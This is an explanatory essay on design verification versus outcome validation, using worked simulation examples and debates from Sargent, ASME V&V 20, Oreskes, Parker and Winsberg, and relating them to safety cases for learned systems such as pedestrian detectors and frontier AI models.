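# Separating design verification from outcome validation in safety cases for learned systems

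## What are design verification, outcome validation and a safety case?

Design verification and outcome validation are two ways of checking a model, a program or a machine before anyone relies on it. Design verification compares how it was built with a theory or a specification, without considering how it performs. Outcome validation compares what it predicts or does with observations, for a stated use. For example, an engineer can verify a bridge's design by working through the load calculations, then validate the finished bridge by parking loaded lorries on it and measuring the sag. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The evidence may come from both kinds of check.

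Much of the vocabulary comes from computer simulation, which began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computer Simulations in Science*, 2013). Validation is the older check. According to Sargent and Balci's *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2017), researchers who modelled military and business operations were already concerned with testing their models in the 1940s. Verification became a problem only later, once there were computer programs that could contain errors.

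### One simulation from theory to output

Suppose an engineer wants to know how hot the inside of a car's brake disc gets on a long descent. She starts from the theory of heat: heat flows from hot places to cold ones, faster where the temperature changes more steeply, and none of it vanishes on the way. If she treats the disc as a flat slab, the theory gives her an equation for the temperature T at depth x and time t:

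∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here α measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. A computer cannot track every point in the slab, so she cuts the slab into slices of width Δx, cuts time into steps of length Δt, and replaces the equation with a rule of arithmetic for each slice i:

new T(i) = T(i) + r × [T(i−1) − 2T(i) + T(i+1)], where r = αΔt/Δx²

This replacement is called discretisation, and the rule only approximates the equation. A programmer turns the rule into code, and a computer runs it to produce a table of temperatures.

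The engineer can make mistakes at every step, and different comparisons catch them. She can compare her equation with the theory and with what she knows about discs, to check whether it was reasonable to ignore the cooling vanes, or to hold α fixed when hot iron spreads heat more slowly than cold iron. In code verification, she compares the program with the algorithm it should implement, and may find a plus sign that should be a minus. In solution verification, she compares the output with the true solution of the equation, or with her best estimate of it. In outcome validation, she puts a thermometer into a real disc, drives down a real hill and compares the readings with the table.

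Code can pass code verification and still produce a useless solution. Suppose the engineer chooses a time step so long that r equals 1, and every slice is at 100 degrees except one in the middle at 101. In the true solution the bump fades away, but the rule, applied correctly, takes the middle slice to 99 degrees, then 103, then 93, then 119. Errors of this kind can grow whenever r exceeds one half. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), separates the two kinds of verification slightly differently. Engineers do code verification on a problem whose answer they already know, and solution verification on the problem at hand, where they can only estimate the error.

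A simulation can pass every earlier check and still disagree with the thermometer on the hill, because the vanes carry off heat that the slab model retains. It can also match the thermometer even though an earlier check would have failed, if two errors cancel.

### Sargent's three checks

Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University, gave the field a standard way to classify these comparisons. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) distinguishes the problem entity (the real disc), the conceptual model (the equation and its assumptions) and the computerised model (the running program), which are connected by three checks.

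- In conceptual-model validation, the modeller decides whether the theories and assumptions are correct and whether the model's structure is reasonable for its purpose.
- In computerised-model verification, the modeller makes sure that the program implements the conceptual model correctly.
- In operational validation, the modeller decides whether the output is accurate enough for the purpose, across the whole range of conditions in which people will use the model.

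Alongside these Sargent puts data validity, the adequacy and correctness of the data that go into building and testing the model.

Sargent treats validity as relative to a purpose, so a disc model may be valid for family cars on mountain roads and invalid for racing. Sargent also says the modeller should fix the acceptable range of accuracy before development starts, or very early in it. Otherwise she could see the results before deciding how much error to accept. Sargent expects a model to go through several versions before it is good enough, with verification and validation repeated after any change.

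This report uses "design verification" for the first two of Sargent's checks, whether the assumptions are sound in theory and whether the program carries them out. The simulation standards use "verification" only for the second. In ASME's module, the word covers mathematical correctness and numerical accuracy, but not whether the equations suit the disc. Engineering standards treat Sargent's first check as a kind of validation.

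Conceptual-model validation involves some observation, which is a reason for the standard usage. Sargent wants modellers to test their assumptions statistically on data from the real system, for instance whether arrivals at a queue really follow the random pattern that the model assumes. Such a check can belong to design verification as long as the data are not the outcomes that the model exists to predict. Measuring α on a lump of iron in a laboratory meets this condition. Adjusting α until the simulation matches the disc's measured temperature on the descent is calibration, and those measurements can then no longer serve as a test of the model. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) offers a fuller scheme that makes the boundary easier to draw. Scientists first validate their theories against data from the system, and the modeller then checks that the conceptual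 model is consistent with those theories, so the design check can take the theory as given. This works for heat in iron, but Sargent notes that for a system nobody has built yet, the theories are only proposed.

### How the words change meaning

Simulation scientists, systems engineers and people who train neural networks each mean something different by "verification" and "validation".

| Field | "Verification" | "Validation" |
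|---|---|---|
| Simulation science | The computer solved the equations correctly | They were the right equations for the purpose |
| Systems engineering | The product meets its specification | The product meets its users' need |
| Machine learning | Often, testing a trained model on data it has not seen | Tuning a model on a "validation set" |
| Usage here | Design verification: the construction agrees with theory or specification | Outcome validation: predictions or behaviour agree with observations |

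The machine-learning row causes the most confusion. Developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose settings such as how long to train, and keep the third for a final test. "Validation" in this sense is part of building the model. A developer who reports that a model "passed verification" because it scored well on the final test is describing outcome validation, even though the phrase sounds like a check of the design. Formal verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Systems engineers' usage also doesn't exactly match the distinction between design verification and outcome validation, since they often verify a product by running it on a test bench and watching what it does.

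The confusion between verification and validation is old. Sargent and Balci found that early writers swapped the two words or used one for both, and a much-cited 1967 article by Naylor and Finger, "Verification of Computer Simulation Models", is about validation. Fishman and Kiviat gave essentially the modern definitions a year later. More than half a century later, the trade magazine Machine Design still described inconsistent usage across industries as an obstacle to common standards, which is why engineers agreed on ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) warns that some of its definitions may have other meanings elsewhere. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, revised in February 2026, has a sentence that calls verification the empirical part and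 validation the mathematical part, the reverse of its own definitions.

### Learned systems and epistemic opacity

A learned system is one whose behaviour depends on parameters set by training on data rather than written by a designer. One example is a car's pedestrian detector, a neural network that takes a camera image and returns boxes around the people in it. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Developers choose the network's shape and the training procedure, but the weights start out more or less random. A training algorithm then runs the network on labelled street scenes and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The finished detector has perhaps tens of millions of weights.

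In the brake simulation, α stands for a property of iron that is listed in a handbook, and the engineer can say why it appears where it does. Sargent calls simulation models structural because they contain the logical and causal relationships of the system, whereas an empirical model, such as a regression, comes purely from data. A neural network trained on street scenes is much closer to the regression.

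Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, holds that verification and validation keep their high-level meanings when a system contains AI. However, it becomes harder to find something to compare the design with. Pullum cites a survey in which engineers listed the lack of an "oracle" among the main difficulties of machine learning, meaning that people often cannot define the right output for each input. For example, no equation defines what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, and even the people who label the images may have to use judgment when a child is half hidden behind a van.

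Philosophers describe such a process, which is hard to see into, as epistemically opaque. Under Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. Relevant elements are, roughly, the ones that matter to trusting the result. Many ordinary processes are opaque in this sense. Bookbinding is opaque to most readers, though they could learn it from a bookbinder in an afternoon. The philosopher Alvarado reasonably objects that calling a technology opaque in this sense does not identify anything distinctive about it.

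Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. More time or better training would not help. Humphreys thought that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings.

The developers of a trained network can print out every weight, but they usually cannot say which weights matter to a given result or what those weights do together. Mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, can succeed only if some of this opacity can be removed, and it seems too early to say whether it can. Either way, trained networks differ from simulations. Nobody can follow the billions of slice updates in a large heat simulation, but the engineer can still check the rule that generates them, because the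 rule came from a theory. A network's developers can check the training program in the same way, but they have no theory from which the finished weights should follow.

### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries where failures kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Before safety cases, developers in sectors such as energy and transport assured safety by following set rules for product design. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics came to think that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

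A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and the evidence on which the argument rests. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim further, into an objective (how safe) and a scope (under what conditions), and they put the burden of proof on the developer: the system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. For the pedestrian detector, with invented figures, a very short case might run like this:

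- Claim: on city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, a car with this detector hits no more pedestrians than a careful human driver would.
- Argument: the car can stop within 30 metres, the detector finds nearly everyone at 40 metres, the remaining misses are rare enough to meet the claim, and the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive.
- Evidence: braking calculations and track trials, a review of the network's design and training images, and detection rates on 50,000 images kept out of training.

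The braking calculations and the design review are design verification, while the track trials and the detection rates are outcome validation. For the brakes, both kinds of evidence support the same step, since physics predicts the stopping distance and the trials confirm it. For the detector, they match less closely. A review of the training images can show that the developers included people in wheelchairs, but not that the network learned to find them, so the case relies on the detection rates for that.

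Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, so a document that shows only that a design follows a standard, or that the developer used the best testing methods, does not qualify. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes stay in the air. The two positions are compatible, because a safety case can draw much of its support from the design and still reach a conclusion about outcomes. Doing so is demanding, and aircraft engineers rely on theories of lift and metal fatigue to connect a design to its outcomes.

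Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have much less evidence to work with. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for such a model, in which the risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. Their evidence is largely tests of what the model can do, attempts by outsiders to make it misbehave, expert opinion and extrapolated trends. Feakins and colleagues criticize such cases for treating a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release.

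Separate evidence about design and outcomes is useful because the two kinds can go wrong for different reasons, so when they agree, each adds to the other. If the design evidence only restates the test results, a reviewer who counts both counts the same evidence twice. No one designed the weights of a learned system, and few people can read them. Can its safety case still keep evidence about the design separate from evidence about outcomes, and what is lost if it can't?

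## How does simulation science carry out the two checks?

Suppose the engineer's car has reached the bottom of the hill and parked, and she now wants to know how fast its brake disc cools. She assumes that the disc loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. Let y be the share of this excess temperature that remains, so that y starts at 1, and let her measure time in units that make the rate of cooling 1. Her equation is then

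dy/dt = −y, with y(0) = 1

and she wants the value of y at t = 1. Calculus gives the exact answer, e^(−1) or 0.3679, so nobody needs a computer for this problem. But because the right answer is available, every error in the checks below can be given a size.

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation by computer, moves forward in steps of length h and treats the rate of cooling as constant within each step:

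new y = y − h × y = (1 − h) × y

Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.3487, twenty steps of 0.05 give 0.3585, and forty steps of 0.025 give 0.3632. All three answers are too low because a real disc cools more slowly as its temperature falls, while Euler's method applies the faster rate from the start of each step to the whole step.

### Code verification and manufactured solutions

To verify the code, the engineer runs the program on a problem with a known answer and checks how the error changes as the steps get shorter. Here the errors are 0.0192, 0.0094 and 0.0046, so each halving of the step roughly halves the error, as expected from theory. In a single step of 0.1 from the start, Euler's method gives 0.9 where the exact value is 0.9048, an error of 0.0048. A step half as long has an error of 0.0012, about a quarter as much, but the program takes twice as many steps, so the total error falls by about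 half. Euler's method therefore has an order of accuracy of 1, meaning the total error shrinks in proportion to h to the power 1. With a second-order method, halving the step would cut the error to a quarter.

The rate at which the error shrinks is more useful than its size. An error of 0.0192 might come from a bug or from long steps, and the engineer can't tell which from its size alone. But if the errors don't halve when the step length is halved, the program is probably not carrying out Euler's method.

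Most equations that matter to engineers have no known solution. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, add that the exact solutions engineers do have often belong to simplified problems, which leave parts of the code unused. The method of manufactured solutions avoids this difficulty by starting from the answer. The engineer picks any convenient function, say y = 1 + t², and then changes the problem until that function solves it. For this y, dy/dt is 2t, whereas her equation requires −(1 + t²). The difference is 1 + 2t + t², and she adds it to the equation as an artificial source of heat:

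dy/dt = −y + (1 + 2t + t²)

The exact answer at t = 1 is now 2. With the source term added, a correct program gives 1.9349, 1.9679 and 1.9841 for the three step lengths, and the errors again halve. If the programmer had typed 0.9 instead of 1 for the cooling rate, the answers would settle near 2.09 however short the steps became, and the engineer would know that something was wrong.

The test still works even though a disc that grows hotter while standing in cold air is physically absurd. Another paper on the method, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, treats code verification as a purely mathematical exercise, so the test problem need not be realistic. The chosen solution only has to be complicated enough to exercise the terms in the code. The check uses no temperature measurements, so a good result can't be due to a lucky match with the data.

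Salari and Knupp, in a report also titled *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, showed that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and used blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it does and does not expose. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, point out that it misses mistakes of the same order as the numerical method. For example, suppose the program for the original cooling problem stops one step early, a common slip. It then gives 0.3874, 0.3774 and 0.3725. The errors are 0.0195, 0.0095 and 0.0047, which halve as they should, so to catch the bug the engineer would have to notice that the results are now on the wrong side of the exact answer. The bug's effect shrinks with the steps, so it matters only to someone who runs the program with long ones.

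### Solution verification

The engineer usually has no exact answer to compare with on the real problem, so she needs reason to believe that shorter steps bring her result closer to the true solution, and an estimate of how far off it still is.

The grounds come from two properties of the numerical scheme. A scheme is consistent if the error made in a single step shrinks to zero faster than the step does. It must shrink faster because shorter steps also mean more of them. Euler's method is consistent, since halving the step cuts its single-step error to a quarter. A scheme is stable if the computed values stay within a fixed bound. The heat-flow rule for the slab was unstable when r was 1. Since r has the square of the slice width in its denominator, halving that width without changing the time step makes r four times as large. An engineer who halves the width to improve accuracy could therefore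 make a stable calculation unstable.

She wants the scheme to converge, meaning that as the steps shrink towards zero, the computed solution should approach the exact one over the whole run. By the Lax theorem, a consistent linear scheme for a well-posed linear problem converges if and only if it is stable. An equation is linear, roughly, if doubling the starting temperatures doubles every later temperature, as it does for the cooling disc. Jebeile and Ardourel emphasize that engineers can establish consistency and stability a priori, from the equations and the scheme, without measurements or other simulations to compare with.

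The Lax theorem covers only linear schemes, which excludes many of the problems for which people build large simulations. A very hot disc also radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and once the engineer includes this, the theorem no longer applies. Other proofs of convergence are available for an equation as simple as hers, but there is usually nothing comparable for turbulent air around a car. This is one reason the philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that verification and validation can be kept apart. Formal methods, which prove properties of the program itself, can fill part of the gap.

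Where proofs run out, engineers look at what the program does as they refine the steps. Suppose that the computed answer follows the pattern

computed value = exact value + C × h^p

where p is the order of accuracy and C is some constant. The exact value, C and p are all unknown, so the engineer needs three runs. If each step is half as long as the one before, the exact value and C drop out when she divides one change by the next:

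p = log(change from first run to second ÷ change from second run to third) ÷ log 2

For the disc, the changes are 0.00981 and 0.00475, which gives an observed order of about 1.05. This is close to the theoretical value of 1, so the runs behave as they should. She can also estimate the error in each run without knowing the exact solution. If each halving removes half of the error, the error left in the third run is about as large as the last change, so the exact answer should be near 0.36323 + 0.00475 = 0.36798. The true value is 0.36788. By the same reasoning, the first run is wrong by about 0.019.

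In two or three dimensions the steps become a grid of cells, and refinement takes much more computation, since halving the spacing in three directions gives eight times as many cells. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) describes the easiest way to obtain the three grids, which is to build the finest one first and then remove every other line in each direction. The expected order also depends on the flow. According to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, a certain second-order scheme for fluids should show p = 2 only where the flow is smooth and free of shocks. Refinement also has a limit, because computers store numbers with limited precision and rounding errors eventually exceed the error that refinement removes. Jebeile and Ardourel cite a 1991 case in which a Patriot missile system stored the number 0.1 in binary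 with 24 bits, which can't represent it exactly. Because of the rounding, a missile failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 servicemen.

In some simulations of turbulence, refining the grid changes the model as well as the accuracy of the solution. Turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and simulations often compute the large ones and approximate the effect of the small ones. In most models of this kind, the cell size determines which eddies count as small. A finer grid therefore changes the equations, and an engineer who sees the answer change can't tell whether the numerical error or the modelling error has changed. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, recommend holding constant the share of turbulent energy that the model approximates while refining the grid.

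Their survey of published results suggests that the field needed something like this. For air or water flowing past a circular cylinder at one much-studied speed, simulations had given drag coefficients from 0.6 to 1.8, while an experiment at nearly the same conditions gave 0.98. The more detailed types of model showed no less scatter, which suggests that modelling error was not the main cause.

### Comparing the simulation with a measurement

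Suppose the real disc cools at a rate of 1.05, slightly faster than the engineer assumed, and she doesn't know this. She measures the disc at t = 1 and finds 0.3499 of its excess temperature left. ASME's standard V&V 20 defines the comparison error as E = S − D, where S is the simulation's result and D is the data.

| Run | S | Numerical error | E | E as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.1 | 0.3487 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.4% |
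| Steps of 0.05 | 0.3585 | −0.009 | +0.009 | +2.4% |
| Steps of 0.025 | 0.3632 | −0.005 | +0.013 | +3.8% |
| Exact solution of her equation | 0.3679 | 0 | +0.018 | +5.1% |

The crudest run fits best, and every improvement in the solution makes the fit worse. Her equation introduces an error of +0.018 and the long steps introduce an error of −0.019, so the two nearly cancel. If she had only the first row, she would probably conclude that her model of cooling was excellent.

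V&V 20 gives engineers a way to avoid this conclusion. It grew out of a US Navy research programme in the late 1990s, whose sponsors wanted to know whether they could trust flow simulations in designing the next generation of ships. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, who chaired the committee that drafted the standard, breaks the comparison error into four parts:

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

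The model error δ_model is what validation is meant to find. The other terms are the errors due to wrong inputs, to the numerical solution and to the measurement. The engineer can't know these three errors, but she can estimate how large each is likely to be, and if they are independent she combines the estimates as

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then probably lies within E ± u_val. The term u_num comes from solution verification and means little unless code verification has already shown that the program solves the intended equations. This form of validation therefore can't start until verification has produced u_num.

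In the example, suppose the thermometer reading is uncertain by 0.002. The rate of 1 is part of the equation, so u_input is zero. The engineer estimates from her three runs that u_num for the first is 0.019, which makes u_val about 0.019 as well. The model error could be anything from about −0.02 to +0.02, roughly 6% of the measured value in either direction, so the match to within 0.4% doesn't show that the model is that accurate. If she had skipped verification and set u_num to zero, she would have put the model error between −0.003 and +0.001, when it is really +0.018.

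She learns more by running the program again with steps of 0.001. E rises to +0.018, but u_num becomes negligible and u_val falls to 0.002. Although the fit looks much worse, she now knows that her equation overestimates the remaining heat by about 5%, and she can look for the reason.

Whether an error counts as model error or input error depends on how she sets up the problem. If she had treated the cooling rate as an input that she looked up, with an uncertainty of 0.03, she would have calculated how much a change that size moves the answer (about 0.011) and entered that as u_input. The wrong rate would then count as an input error, not a model error.

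Coleman gives rules for reading the result. If E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E. If E is no larger than u_val, the model error is probably no larger than the combined error from the other sources, and the comparison can't narrow it further. Pereira and colleagues' simulations of drag on a cylinder include both cases. When their model approximated all of the turbulence, E was +27.1% and the uncertainty was 1.5%, so the model error was clearly large. When it approximated half of the turbulent energy, E fell to +5.7%, but the uncertainty was 32.2%, so the drop doesn't show that the model was much better. At a quarter, E was almost the same size, at −5.4%, but the uncertainty was only 3.9%, so we can learn much more about the model from this comparison.

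The formula for u_val also assumes that the simulation and the data have no errors in common. If they do, V&V 20 requires a more complicated version. They can share errors when an engineer uses the same measured temperature as an input to the simulation and to calculate the experimental result. In one of the standard's cases, engineers want to know the heat entering the wall of a combustion duct, but nobody measures it. They infer it from temperatures on the outside of the duct, using another model of how heat passes through the wall. The "data" in that comparison are therefore partly the output of a second simulation, which has its own modelling errors. Jebeile and Ardourel mention a more common substitute for measurements, which is to compare results with those of another code that has already passed validation. This comparison would not reveal any mistake that the two codes share.

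Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the standard's validation procedure estimates the model error but does not decide whether that error is acceptable. An older approach, which Balci developed in his 1981 dissertation, treats validation as a statistical test with two possible mistakes. As Sargent and Balci recount, rejecting a valid model is the model builder's risk, and accepting an invalid one is the model user's risk. This approach usefully shows who suffers from each mistake. But a "pass" doesn't show how large the error might be, which a later user with stricter needs would want to know.

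### When two errors cancel

More data of the same kind would not expose the engineer's lucky match. With steps of 0.1, Euler's method multiplies y by 0.9 each time, as if the disc were cooling smoothly at a rate of 1.054. The true rate is 1.05, so the badly solved wrong equation matches the real disc to within 0.4% at every step up to t = 1. The engineer could take readings all along the cooling curve and become steadily more confident.

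Changing the conditions does expose it. Suppose a strong wind doubles the rate of cooling, to 2.1 in reality and to 2 in the model. With the same steps of 0.1, the program now gives 0.1074, about 12% below the measured 0.1225. The two errors no longer cancel because the wind increases one more than the other. As a share of the measured value, the error from the wrong rate grows from 5% to 10.5%, while the error from the long steps grows from about 5.5% to 23%. Steps of 0.05 would happen to match the windy measurement to within 1%, so an engineer who chose the step length that best fitted the measurements would choose a different length for each wind.

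Pereira and colleagues encountered the same problem when simulating flow past a cylinder. One of their coarser models seemed to predict the length of the region of backward flow behind the cylinder better than the more detailed models did. They attribute this to errors cancelling out, because imperfect knowledge of the flow entering the experiment shortened the region in the simulation, while modelling and numerical errors lengthened it. They also found a better model that looked worse. On their two coarsest grids, the model that approximated the least turbulence had larger errors than one that approximated more, because the grids were too coarse for the small eddies it was meant to compute. In both cases, a reader who saw only the comparison with experiment would have ranked the models wrongly.

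A verified solution can still come from a bad model. In another test case, a decaying vortex, the cruder model's numerical uncertainty late in the run was small, which showed that the computer had solved the equations well. Its results were still far from the reference values because the equations were a poor model of that flow.

According to Sargent and Balci, Naylor and Finger wanted to combine three demands: modellers should derive the model correctly from clearly stated assumptions, they should test each assumption against observation, and the model should get its outcomes right. Some people would require only the third and disregard the model's assumptions and structure, a position that Naylor and Finger's 1967 article calls positive economics. Naylor and Finger thought this was insufficient on its own, and the cooling disc example supports their view. The coarse program gives good enough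 answers for a parked car in still air, but only someone who knows why it works there can tell that it will give poor answers in wind.

### Calibration and the conditions of use

The engineer might respond to her measurement by calibrating the cooling rate to it, but this helps only if she removes the numerical error first. If she calibrates the program with steps of 0.1, she gets a rate of 0.997. The fit is now perfect, but the rate is further from the truth than her original guess because it compensates for the numerical error. When she doubles the rate for the windy day, her prediction is still off by about 12%. If she instead shortens the steps to 0.001 and then calibrates to the same measurement by the same method, she gets a rate of 1.049, because only the error in the rate is left to correct. Her prediction for the windy day is then right to within about 0.1%.

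The fit to 0.3499 does not test the model in either case. ASME's teaching module on validation uses the word "prediction" only for outputs whose corresponding measurements played no part in developing the model, or don't exist. The windy day is a test as long as she has not used its data. The same rule applies to less obvious adjustments. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) works through a model of a finned-tube heat exchanger, then a second model that includes how well heat crosses the join between fin and tube. An engineer who adds a term like this because the first comparison went badly has used that data to develop the model, so she needs fresh data to find out whether the new model is better or just more flexible.

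Even an honestly obtained validation result applies only to the conditions of the experiment. Hills (2010) writes in *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* that the standard quantifies accuracy for a specified variable at a specified validation point, when the simulation reproduces the conditions of the experiment. It gives the engineer an error for one disc in still air. She wants to use the model for other discs in other weather, but the formula for u_val has no term for them.

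ASME's module describes this as a relation between two domains. The validation domain is the range of conditions spanned by the experiments, and the intended-use domain is the range in which people will rely on the model. If the intended use lies inside the validation domain, the user interpolates between tested cases. If it lies outside, the user extrapolates and needs reasons to think the model still holds there. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons and engineering laboratory, explain that uncertainty about the model's form or parameter values carries over to new uses of the model, while uncertainty in a particular experiment's measurements does not. The wrong cooling rate does carry over, so an engineer who had isolated it could work out that an error of 5% in still air means about 10% in the wind. She could not do this with the raw figure of 0.4%, which combines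 two errors that change at different rates.

Reasons for extrapolating can come from theory. *Validation in Fusion Research* (2008), a set of guidelines for physicists who simulate hot plasmas, uses a separate term, "qualification", for a theoretical specification of where a model and its approximations should apply. For the disc, the specification might be that the cooling law holds up to a stated temperature, above which radiation becomes important. The guidelines also rank measurable quantities by how many effects combine to determine them. The final temperature of a disc on a real descent would rank as highly combined, since braking, conduction, airflow and radiation all contribute to it and errors in one can offset errors in another. Such errors are easier to detect if engineers validate the parts before the whole, as ASME notes they often do in complex systems.

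### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

The geologist and historian Naomi Oreskes, with Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They took "verify" to mean establishing that something is true. A mathematician can do that in a closed system, where the conclusions depend only on the premises, but natural systems are open. Someone who models groundwater around a nuclear waste repository knows the properties of the rock at a few boreholes and must guess them everywhere else, and unexpected outside influences can affect the groundwater during the thousands of years the model covers.

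They also pointed out that a correct prediction doesn't prove a model true, since a different model might predict the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled. The cooling disc is a small example of both. Agreement with observations can therefore confirm a model, in the sense of adding support, but never establish that it is true. Checking a numerical solution against an exact one can't establish this either, because both could be equally unlike the world. Oreskes and her co-authors worried that words like "validated" would lead the public and officials to think a model had been shown to be reliable when it had only passed some tests.

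This dispute is partly about words. Engineers who follow V&V 20 define validation by a model's intended uses and do not claim to have shown that the model is true. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this idea into a more general reply, most fully in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). On her view, evaluation should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Every model is false in some respect, so users learn very little from finding out that a model is false. They need to know whether it will do a given job for particular users in particular circumstances, and a false model may do that job very well. The coarse disc program solves a false model badly, but it is still adequate for predicting, to within 1%, how a parked car's brakes cool in still air.

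Parker's view seems to me the better account of what modellers are trying to find out, but much of the difficulty that Oreskes and her co-authors described remains.

The claim that a model is adequate for a purpose is about cases that nobody has observed yet. The engineer can test her program again on a windy day, but nobody can wait ten thousand years to test a model of a repository. Users of that model have to rely on reasons for expecting it to keep working: that its equations express well-tested physics, that the computer solved them accurately, and that conditions underground will stay within the range where the physics applies. A good fit to past observations can't supply these reasons by itself, as the first row of the engineer's table shows.

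## Can the two checks be kept apart in simulation?

The engineer could tell her numerical error from her modelling error because her equation has an exact solution and takes very little computation to solve again with shorter steps. Climate modellers have neither advantage. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that scientists who simulate systems such as climate, galaxies and fluids can't keep verification and validation apart, even though their manuals tell them to.

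His argument extends a problem that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. Scientists can't test a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction from it, they also have to assume that their instruments work and that nothing else is disturbing the result. If the prediction fails, they learn only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Philosophers call this holism. The engineer faced a small version of this problem on the windy day, when her program's answer was 12% too low. She couldn't tell from that comparison alone whether the cooling rate or the step length was to blame. She found out by using other checks that didn't involve a thermometer, and Winsberg thinks modellers of complex systems mostly lack such checks.

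### Winsberg's argument

Winsberg's first premise is that when a model is complex and non-linear, modellers can rarely give a strong mathematical argument that their output is close to the true solution of the equations they started from. Suppose, for example, that small errors in a simulated atmosphere double every two days. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error of one part in a million grows as large as the weather itself in 40 days. Halving the starting error delays this by only two days. To predict the weather on a particular day a year ahead, modellers would need a starting error about 10^49 times smaller than one part in a million. Climate modellers instead want averages over many years, and it is much harder to prove anything about how close those are to the averages of the true solution.

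The second premise concerns what modellers do instead. According to Jebeile and Ardourel, modellers compare their output mainly with observations, but also with known solutions of special cases, other simulations, and rough expectations about how the system should respond to a change. Most of these comparisons test the equations and the method of solving them together. If the output matches the data, the equations may be good and the solution accurate, or errors in the two may have cancelled out.

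Winsberg concludes that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once". Modellers try to stay faithful to theory, mathematics, physical intuition and data at the same time, and they trust the results because these efforts converge. They don't first establish that the solution is accurate and then check the equations.

The way climate models develop makes this worse. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, sets out the cycle that Winsberg describes. Modellers write equations from well-established physics, discretise them and compare the output with data. If the two disagree, they change either the equations or the numerical scheme, guided by intuition and by what seems to work, and compare again. After many rounds, the equations may contain terms that are there only because they improved the output.

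Winsberg's first premise is about how strong the mathematical evidence is, so it doesn't establish the conclusion, which is about whether that evidence is separate from the other evidence. A grid-refinement study of turbulent air may be inconclusive, but it still uses no measurements of the air. When the mathematical evidence is weak, modellers depend more on the overall fit, which is a serious problem but doesn't merge the two kinds of evidence. Winsberg needs a stronger argument to show that they merge.

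### Equations that offset numerical errors

He makes a stronger claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents. Modellers sometimes choose their equations to cancel the errors of the numerical method. It is then unclear what verification would mean, because nobody wants an accurate solution to those equations.

The cooling disc shows the difficulty. Suppose the engineer reads in a handbook that the disc cools at a rate of 1.05, but her computer is too slow for steps shorter than 0.1. She knows that Euler's method makes the disc cool too fast with steps this long, so she enters a lower rate, 0.997. The program gives 0.350 at t = 1, which is correct to three decimal places. However, the equation in her code is now dy/dt = −0.997y, whose exact solution at t = 1 is 0.369, more than 5% too high. Shortening the steps would therefore solve her equation more accurately but make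 her answer for the disc less accurate.

She can still verify this program by comparing it with the equation it is meant to approximate, which has a rate of 1.05. A line of algebra shows that the program does approximate it at this step length. She got 0.997 from the handbook and her knowledge of Euler's method, without measuring any disc's temperature. When she calibrated the program to the thermometer, she got the same number but had no reason for it apart from the fit. An equation that offsets a numerical error can therefore keep the two checks separate, depending on how the modeller found the offset.

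The standard example from science is the Arakawa operator. In 1956 the meteorologist Norman Phillips ran one of the first simulations of global atmospheric circulation. It behaved realistically for about a month of simulated time, and then the computed flow broke up. Phillips later traced this kind of failure to the grid. When two waves in a fluid interact, they produce shorter waves, and some of these are too short for the grid to represent. They appear on the grid as longer waves, so their energy is added at the wrong wavelengths and can grow without limit, even with shorter time steps.

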